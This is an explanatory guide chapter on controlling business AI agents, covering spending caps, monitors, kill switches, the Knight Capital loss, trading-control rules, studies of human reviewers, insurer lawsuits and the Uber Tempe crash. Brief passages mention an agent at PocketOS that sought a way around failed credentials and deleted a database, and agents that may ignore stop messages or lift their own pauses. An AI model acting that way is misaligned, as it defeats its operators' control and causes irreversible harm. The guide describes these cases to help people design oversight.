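Suppose the retailer's agent pays about 250 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, or about $10,000 in total. The retailer sets three caps on what the agent may pay without an employee's approval: $100 per refund, $200 per customer in any 30 days, and $12,000 in any 24 hours. At 6 p.m. one day, just after the staff leave, a fault makes the agent start paying $100 to customer after customer, 12 times a minute, and nobody notices until 9 a.m.

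| Caps in force | Most that one customer can receive in 30 days | Most that the agent can pay overnight |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund | No fixed limit | $1,080,000 |
| Also $200 per customer | $200 | $1,080,000 |
| Also $12,000 per 24 hours | $200 | $12,000 |

The cap per refund does little by itself, because the agent could make 10,800 payments in 15 hours at that rate. Adding the cap per customer stops a fraudster from collecting a $1,000 claim in ten parts, but it does not limit the loss from a fault that pays a different customer each time. A fraudster with 100 false accounts could still collect $20,000. The daily cap limits the overnight loss in both cases, though the fraudster could return for the rest the next day.

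A daily cap that resets at midnight allows larger losses than a rolling cap, which covers any 24 hours. With the reset, the agent can pay $12,000 before midnight and another $12,000 after, doubling the possible overnight loss. Over a weekend, from Friday at 6 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m., the greatest possible loss is $48,000 with the reset and $36,000 with a rolling cap.

The payment software has to keep the spending total, since an agent that keeps its own may get it wrong. The software also has to reserve each amount before it approves the payment. Otherwise, if $100 of the daily budget remains and 50 copies of the agent check it at the same moment, each finds enough money for a $100 refund, and together they pay $5,000. If the software reserves the first $100 before it answers the next request, it rejects the other 49.

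These caps cover only refunds. If the agent can also send replacement grinders or issue discount codes, the retailer needs to count their value against the same budget. Caps on payments do not limit the harm the agent causes by wrongly refusing refunds.

### What tight limits cost

A lower daily cap reduces the maximum loss but interrupts the agent more often. If refunds arrive independently and their amounts have a standard deviation of $25, the daily total has a standard deviation of about $750. A cap of $12,000 would then stop the agent once or twice a year. A cap of $10,500 would reduce the maximum daily loss by $1,500 but stop the agent about one day in four. Refunds do not arrive independently in practice, because a faulty batch or the weeks after Christmas can double them, so the retailer would need to raise the cap or have staff ready then.

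The cost of an interruption depends on whether employees take over the remaining requests. If they do, at $1 per request, an interruption on a busy afternoon might cost the retailer $50. If the requests wait until Monday, some customers may complain to their bank or shop elsewhere.

Restricting information can make an agent's decisions worse. The refund agent would handle cracked grinders better if it could read the warehouse note about the damaged batch. The retailer can give it read-only access to such notes. This access still carries a risk, as the leaked passwords show, so the retailer should provide the notes rather than the whole warehouse system.

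Limits that block ordinary work also encourage people to bypass them. An engineer whose agent stops five times a day to wait ten minutes for access loses up to 50 minutes, and may be tempted to give it an administrator's token. The agent may also look for a way around the limits, as the one at PocketOS did when its credentials failed. A firm can reduce both problems by instructing agents to stop and report when a system denies them access, and by giving staff a quick way to grant a token with narrow permissions for an hour.

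A firm that does not know what access an agent needs can start it on a test system, record which permissions it uses over a month, and remove the rest. The record will miss rare tasks, such as closing the accounts at year-end. The agent will fail at those tasks until someone restores the permissions they require, but this usually does less harm than leaving those permissions in place all year.

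## Automatic checks and emergency stops

An agent can lose a lot of money without exceeding its permissions. The faulty refund agent in the last example paid out $100 twelve times a minute, so it could use up its $12,000 daily budget in ten minutes. To lose less than that, the retailer needs software that detects the fault and stops the agent, even when the staff have gone home for the night.

For losses that build up over time, a simple relation applies:

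loss ≈ loss rate × (time to detect + time to stop).

The refund agent loses $1,200 a minute. If an alert takes three minutes to reach a manager, and the manager needs another four to log in and suspend the agent, the fault costs $8,400. Software that detected the fault within two minutes and suspended the agent at once would keep the loss below $2,400.

The relation does not help with a loss that happens all at once. An agent deleted PocketOS's database with a single request, so a monitor that detected the deletion a second later would have been too late. Only a check before the agent acts can prevent such a loss.

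### From the first check to recovery

A pre-action check is ordinary software that examines each request before carrying it out. For a refund, it can confirm that the order exists, that the amount does not exceed the price paid, and that nobody has refunded the order already. It would still have approved the $80 refund that went to the wrong customer with the same name, because her order was genuine too.

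Such a check also needs a sensible point of comparison. The two programs that drove up the price of a book on Amazon raised it by about 27% a round, so a check that rejected only single increases above 30% would have allowed every round. If the check had instead rejected any price more than double the last one a person had approved, it would have blocked the third increase on a book approved at $50.

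Monitors track totals instead of single actions. The retailer's agent pays about 250 refunds a day, or fewer than two every ten minutes, so a monitor could suspend it when it attempts a 21st refund within ten minutes. The faulty agent would reach that limit in less than two minutes, after paying $2,000. False alarms would be rare, since even at three times its average pace the agent would pay only about five refunds in ten minutes.

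Subtler faults take longer to detect. Suppose the agent receives 300 requests a day and normally refuses one in six, and a fault doubles that share. Over the next 60 requests it will refuse about 20 instead of the usual 10, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But 60 requests take almost five hours to arrive, and by then the agent has wrongly turned away about ten customers.

When a monitor detects a problem, it can alert a person or pause the agent automatically. Pausing makes sense if false alarms are cheap. If a pause costs $50 in extra staff time, and a real fault would let the agent spend the remaining $10,000 of the day's budget, pausing is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 200 is real. The retailer has to make sure the agent cannot lift the pause itself.

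A kill switch halts all of an agent's actions at once. It should cut off something the agent needs and cannot restore, such as its payment credential, because the agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. It also has to stop every running copy of the agent and every queued request. Firms should practise using it so that they do not have to improvise during an attack, as Binance did.

Recovery means finding out what the agent changed, reversing it where possible, and restarting safely. A firm can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it may not get back a refund that the customer has already spent. Engineers often repair faulty software by rolling it back to an earlier version, which is usually sensible but made matters worse at Knight Capital.

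### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes how Knight's software failed on 1 August 2012. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The failure began with a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, that counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders without limit.

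In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which function the software runs. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30 on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

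When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent a continuous stream of orders. Engineers searched for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, so new orders activated Power Peg on those too.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trades affected other investors too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

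### What an earlier stop would have saved

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, but it probably did not build up evenly. Knight lost the money on positions it still held after the stop, and a large position costs more per share to sell because the selling pushes the price down. If the cost per share rises in proportion to the size of the position, the total loss grows with the square of the time. The table gives both estimates, assuming Knight traded at a steady pace.

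| Knight stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss, if it grows evenly | Loss, if it grows with the square of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.15 billion | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $0.74 billion | $51 million | $6 million |
| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $460 million |

On either estimate, stopping after five minutes would have saved Knight more than $400 million. It might have saved even more, because the failed repair probably made SMARS trade faster later.

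Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up when the market opened, but stopping the system took most of the 45 minutes. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers tried to diagnose the fault first. Disconnecting SMARS would have lost Knight some business that morning, but that loss would have been small compared with the $10 million a minute the fault was costing.

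Software could have stopped the orders sooner than any person could. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace, they would have exceeded it in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring tool did not display the limit or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

An automatic stop on that account might have caused false alarms, because the account also held positions from other sources. Comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it would have been more precise. The 212 customer orders led to an average of about 19,000 trades each, so even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault.

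Knight knew how to build automatic stops, since its software already halted trading for some strategies in one trading group when losses passed a limit. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not check broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

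### The rules for trading firms

A trading firm has a reason to leave out checks, because each one slows it down when it is racing its rivals. Requiring the same checks of every firm reduces the temptation to skip them. It also protects other investors, who can lose money when a firm's safeguards fail but have no influence over those safeguards.

The US rule comes from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) and covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. A broker must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed its preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear mistaken because of their price, size or duplication of other orders. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

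This market access rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls, but they mainly confirmed that the existing ones worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. An annual review and a signature therefore achieve little unless someone looks for missing controls.

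Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists failings it has found at firms. Some set limits too loosely for their kind of business or exempted certain types of order. Others raised a limit for the day without making sure it went back down, a mistake the retailer could easily make after raising its refund cap for Christmas. Brokers must also keep "direct and exclusive control" of their limits, but some let an exchange set them. The guidance does not indicate how common these failings are.

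FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order from reaching the market, from soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. The retailer's $100 limit is a soft block, since an employee can approve a larger refund. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released each order and that a supervisor review their reasons.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific. Before releasing a trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market, set limits on its orders and positions, and have a designated person authorise it. Every year, the firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

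During trading, the firm's monitoring systems must generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds. The standard also requires price limits for single orders and over a period, which addresses the weakness of the 30% check on the Amazon book. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

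The standard also requires "kill functionality", which it defines as the ability to cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders immediately. This alone would not have saved Knight, because its losses came from completed trades and SMARS kept sending new orders. The limit on repeated executions would have been more useful.

Both sets of rules are still in place. The online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *Title 17 Commodity and Securities Exchanges*, included the market access rule in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) describes a June proposal to abolish Rule 611, which is meant to prevent trades at worse prices than those available on other exchanges. The market access rule would need only amendments to match the proposal. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reported in October that changes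 could come in early 2027.

In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing on areas where national supervisors had taken different approaches, including pre-trade controls and testing. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises trading firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. The EU standard does not mention AI, but according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. The UK kept its own version of the standard after leaving the EU.

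### When stopping does harm

A stopped refund agent keeps customers waiting, but a driverless taxi that stops in the wrong place may cause a crash in a fast lane, block an ambulance or strand its passenger on a railway crossing. A taxi's emergency stop therefore has to start a manoeuvre, not simply cut the power, and the right manoeuvre depends on the fault. A taxi that loses one camera may still be able to pull over using its other sensors, while one that can no longer steer may have to brake where it is.

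Software can also stop halfway through a transaction. Suppose the refund agent sends the money first and then marks the order as refunded. If the retailer stops it between those two steps, the order won't be marked as refunded, and the agent may pay the customer again after it restarts. The retailer can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment software reject any number it has already processed.

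An emergency stop can also expose a trading firm to more risk, because trading firms often hold positions that offset each other. A firm may buy shares and immediately sell something similar, so that a general fall in prices costs it little. If trading stops between the purchase and the sale, the firm bears the full risk. Knight's unwanted positions partly offset each other. If all share prices had fallen by 1% after the stop, Knight would have lost $35 million on the shares it owned and gained $31.5 million on those it had sold short. Closing all the short positions first would have removed that protection.

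A badly designed stop can prevent a firm from protecting itself. If a market maker's kill switch blocks every outgoing message, it also blocks requests to cancel orders, leaving the firm's stale quotes on the exchange, where faster rivals can trade against them. The EU standard requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and to have another way of managing the remaining orders and positions.

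To stop an agent safely, a firm has to decide in advance which actions the agent may finish, which it must abandon, and who takes over. Whoever takes over needs a list of unfinished cases and access that still works after the firm cancels the agent's credentials. Someone has to confirm that the fault is gone before the agent is restarted. Knight's engineers could have tested their rollback without losing money if they had disconnected the servers first.

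### Refunds, prices and live systems

Other firms can adopt many of these safeguards without a rule that requires them.

| Safeguard in trading | Refund agent | Pricing agent | Agent that changes live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order | Highest refund | Lowest and highest price | List of permitted commands |
| Limit on repeated actions | Refunds in ten minutes | Total price change in a week | Servers changed in an hour |
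| Emergency stop | Cancel the payment credential | Return to the last approved prices | Revoke access and leave the system running |
| Testing before release | Past requests with known answers | Simulated rivals that react to its prices | A copy with separate credentials |

Refund agents can use slower and more thorough checks than trading agents because they are not in a race. The retailer could also hold each payment for a while before sending it. The loss relation then becomes

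loss ≈ loss rate × (time to detect + time to stop − holding time),

and the loss is zero if the holding time is longer than the other two combined. In the earlier example, nobody noticed the fault for 15 hours. With a 24-hour hold, the retailer could have cancelled every mistaken payment the next morning. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, so the retailer might hold only refunds above $50 or those in an unusual burst.

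Unlike most other firms, trading firms can calculate the value of their positions at any moment. A retailer has no running total of the customers it has wrongly refused, and an employer has no running total of the good applicants its screening agent has rejected. A monitor can detect that refusals have doubled, but if the agent has made the same mistake since its first day, the refusal rate will look normal. Someone has to examine individual decisions to find such a mistake.

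## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

An employee can review an agent's decision before it takes effect, while the agent is acting, or afterwards. At the retailer, the employee might approve an $800 refund before the agent pays it, watch refunds on a screen as the agent pays them, or check some of the day's refunds the next morning.

Requiring a reviewer's approval in advance can prevent an irreversible mistake, but it delays every decision. Monitoring the agent as it works helps only if harm builds up slowly enough for someone to intervene. A later check comes too late to prevent the deletion of a database, but it can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single case, such as an agent refusing every claim about a cracked lid.

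*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should do more of this work before the agent starts. Its example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She gains little from having an agent if she approves every reply, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may learn too late that it disclosed unpublished work. The paper proposes that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must ask her, and revise them after inspecting its log. The retailer's $100 limit is a rule of this kind, but someone has to foresee which cases will need a person.

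### How many people review takes

If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take about 333 hours a day, which would fill the eight-hour workdays of about 42 people.

The firm can review fewer cases instead. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier refund examples: a 2% error rate, a 60% catch rate, and a second model that flags 10% of cases as doubtful, with half of all errors falling in that 10%.

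| Cases reviewed | Hours a day | Full-time reviewers | Errors caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 333 | 42 | 120 |
| The most doubtful 10% | 33 | 4 | 60 |
| A random 5% | 17 | 2 | 6 |

Reviewers catch far more errors per hour in the doubtful cases than in the random sample. The firm still needs the random sample to find out what goes wrong in cases that the second model rates as safe.

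A full-time reviewer at this pace sees 240 cases a day, about five of them wrong. If a better agent gets only 0.1% of cases wrong, the reviewer will see one error roughly every four days. People find it hard to stay alert for something so rare. Baum and colleagues note that attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar.

Reviewers also reject correct decisions. If the 42 reviewers remove 120 errors but overturn 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 196 errors, and the firm ends the day with 276 wrong decisions instead of 200. They reduce the total only if they overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the correct decisions. A firm may still accept more errors overall if the ones its reviewers catch are much more expensive than the ones they add.

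### What a reviewer needs

To catch an agent's mistakes, a reviewer needs time, information, competence, authority and a reason to disagree. For example, an agent might propose an $800 refund after opening the wrong customer's order. The employee reviewing the refund needs time to open the order. The screen has to show information that the agent did not select, such as the customer's address, because a summary of the wrong order can look consistent. The employee also has to know that two customers may share a name, and must be allowed to reject the refund.

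Even then, the employee may have little reason to reject it. If the retailer measures staff by the number of cases they close per hour, someone who stops to investigate will look slow. The retailer could instead reward staff for finding errors, though it would also have to check for needless rejections.

People can lose skills when they rely on software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Before the centres introduced an AI that points out such growths, the doctors found at least one in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, the rate was 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But a firm that plans to have staff take over from a failed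 agent should let them practise without it.

### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead them to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission).

Governments relied on human oversight of algorithms before anyone had shown that it worked. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable while shifting responsibility to front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to provide evidence that people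 can oversee it.

Green's argument drew partly on experiments. In 2019, Green and Yiling Chen had people judge the risk posed by criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that seeing the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions under some conditions. But the participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect whether any defendant went free.

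The broadest evidence on human-AI teams comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, the teams did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. They fell short of the better one by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small gap.

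Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are better at a task than the AI seem to be better at judging when to trust it. Teams also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, although few of the experiments involved creating content.

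Adding a reviewer to an agent that already outperforms a firm's staff may therefore make the average decision worse. The experiments do not show that such a firm should drop review, because most of them measured accuracy and not how much harm different mistakes cause.

More recent studies measure automation bias directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The suggestions improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Other studies have found mixed effects of time pressure.

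*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the US Military Academy and of the general public made an identification, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. One group switched to follow wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, so a catch rate measured on one kind of reviewer may not apply to another. The experiment covered only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. A refund reviewer who sees only what the agent flags can also make errors of omission by missing a case the agent didn't flag. These are harder to measure because the reviewer never makes a decision about the missed case.

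The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. If the retailer's screen lets staff approve a refund with one click but requires a written explanation for a rejection, staff will probably approve more refunds than they should.

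Asking people to look up an AI's answers may not help them catch its mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. In one, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. In the other, seeing arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate when the AI was wrong, but did not help overall.

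Professionals may do better at their own jobs than these experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine that did used paid online participants who had no stake in the answers. The few studies that found automation bias among experts on realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of it. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the question, and an employee who must close 240 cases a day may work more like a hurried online participant than a specialist.

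A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing cases with known errors into their work. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The share of decisions they approve is much less useful, because it also depends on how often the agent is right. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an approval rate of 93% for coding agents' requests, but a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the decisions of an agent that is right 98% of the time.

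### Programmers who stop approving each step

The best record of how people supervise agents in practice comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models. Some of the data comes from its coding agent, Claude Code, which asks the user to approve each action by default. Users can turn this off and let the agent approve its own actions.

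| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it stops. In the first row, new users had fewer than 50 previous sessions, and experienced users had about 750.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic calls active monitoring. The company concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

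The developer Simon Willison, who writes of "confirmation fatigue", also doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will lead to safe behaviour.

Interruptions do not measure how many errors users catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had received enough help. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who dislike the agent may quit early, so those who reach 750 sessions could have been more trusting from the start.

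Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, and human involvement therefore falls as the agent's work becomes harder to check.

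These percentages are upper limits. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions, and found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Claude can also miss a later check outside the data. The study covers one company's models, and almost half of the actions by other companies' agents were in software engineering. Nobody could tell whether some of the riskiest actions were real or part of a test. Anthropic also sells these agents, so it has an interest in rules that let them work with less approval.

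Anthropic acknowledges that programming is unusually easy to supervise because a user can run the code and see whether it works. An insurance reviewer has no such test for a refused claim. Supervision is also harder for a firm with many agents than for a programmer watching one. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports that governance staff described companies with thousands of agents and said it was difficult to keep human oversight of every one. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, but the concern is reasonable because each additional agent adds work to review.

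### Doctors who sign insurers' refusals

Patients have sued two US health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, alleging that software made the real decisions to refuse coverage, even though human reviewers had formal authority over every refusal. Both companies deny the allegation, and neither court has yet decided who is right.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna's coverage policy does not list that diagnosis as a reason for the treatment, the system sends the claim to one of the company's doctors, who can sign the refusal. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* cites a report by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on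 each.

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors would have spent 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Two minutes each would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. A doctor who looks at a list of 100 claims for two minutes and signs them all together also averages 1.2 seconds per claim, and the patients allege that Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches.

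Cigna responds in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which contains both sides' positions. The company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and argues that PxDx speeds up the approval of covered treatments. It adds that its doctors can work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflect the medical evidence, and that patients can appeal. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that, according to the company, only a small subset of services goes through the system.

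This defence is partly reasonable, since ordinary software can compare two codes more reliably than a tired doctor can. But if a clinic has entered the wrong diagnosis, a doctor who sees only the same codes as the software will make the same mistake. The patient's medical record might reveal the error, but nobody can read a medical record in a second. If Cigna's account is right, the doctor's signature does little to protect patients whose diagnosis was entered wrongly.

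In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The claim for unpaid benefits failed because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*. Some of the patients could still pursue claims that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair-competition law. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the patients may sue on behalf of everyone affected. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

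UnitedHealth's system, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

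Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also explains the widely quoted "90% error rate". The patients allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 99,800 refusals may be far lower, though they could still include many thousands of mistakes. Appeals alone cannot show how many, but an insurer could estimate the number by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

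In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group responds that its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, physiotherapists and similar professionals, and about 122 doctors as medical directors. According to the company, coordinators may approve care, but only a medical director can refuse it, after reviewing the individual patient's case and without relying on nH Predict, which the company describes as a discharge-planning tool.

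The same document states that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies. The software can therefore influence when a doctor first considers ending someone's care, even if the doctor then decides independently. According to Potter, internal documents show that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the software's prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the company enforced the target, coordinators had a strong reason not to disagree with the software.

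In 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement, and how it rewarded and disciplined coordinators. The company did not have to disclose the source code.

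The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company introduced both at about the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the software and how much from new staff and policies. In August the two sides were still arguing over the company's defences and, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs had not yet asked to sue on behalf of all affected patients.

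### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the person behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

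The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could make the car brake dangerously. The company relied on the driver to act during that second, but the software did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

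Vasquez had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. They named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Some months earlier, Uber had gone from two people per test car to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage.

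Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

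Vasquez only partly fits the description. She had a working brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and a phone distracted her. But Uber gave one person a job in which almost nothing happened for hours, rarely checked her work, and relied on her to brake during the one second when its software would not. Courts can hold a careless operator responsible without treating her carelessness as the whole explanation. The description applies more directly to a Cigna doctor or a refund reviewer who approves hundreds of cases a day at a pace the employer has set.

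### Review that loosens in stages

Utah is testing an AI prescriber whose work doctors check most at the start. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the pilot, which began in October with an AI from Nolla Health. The AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other skin treatments.

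| Stage | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th patient | Review decisions afterwards |
| After that | Check a weekly sample |

The stages give doctors a manageable number of cases while there is still little evidence, and the short list limits the harm from any mistake. The 100 approvals would take less than four hours at two minutes each. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, had to sign so many refusals that they had little time for each one.

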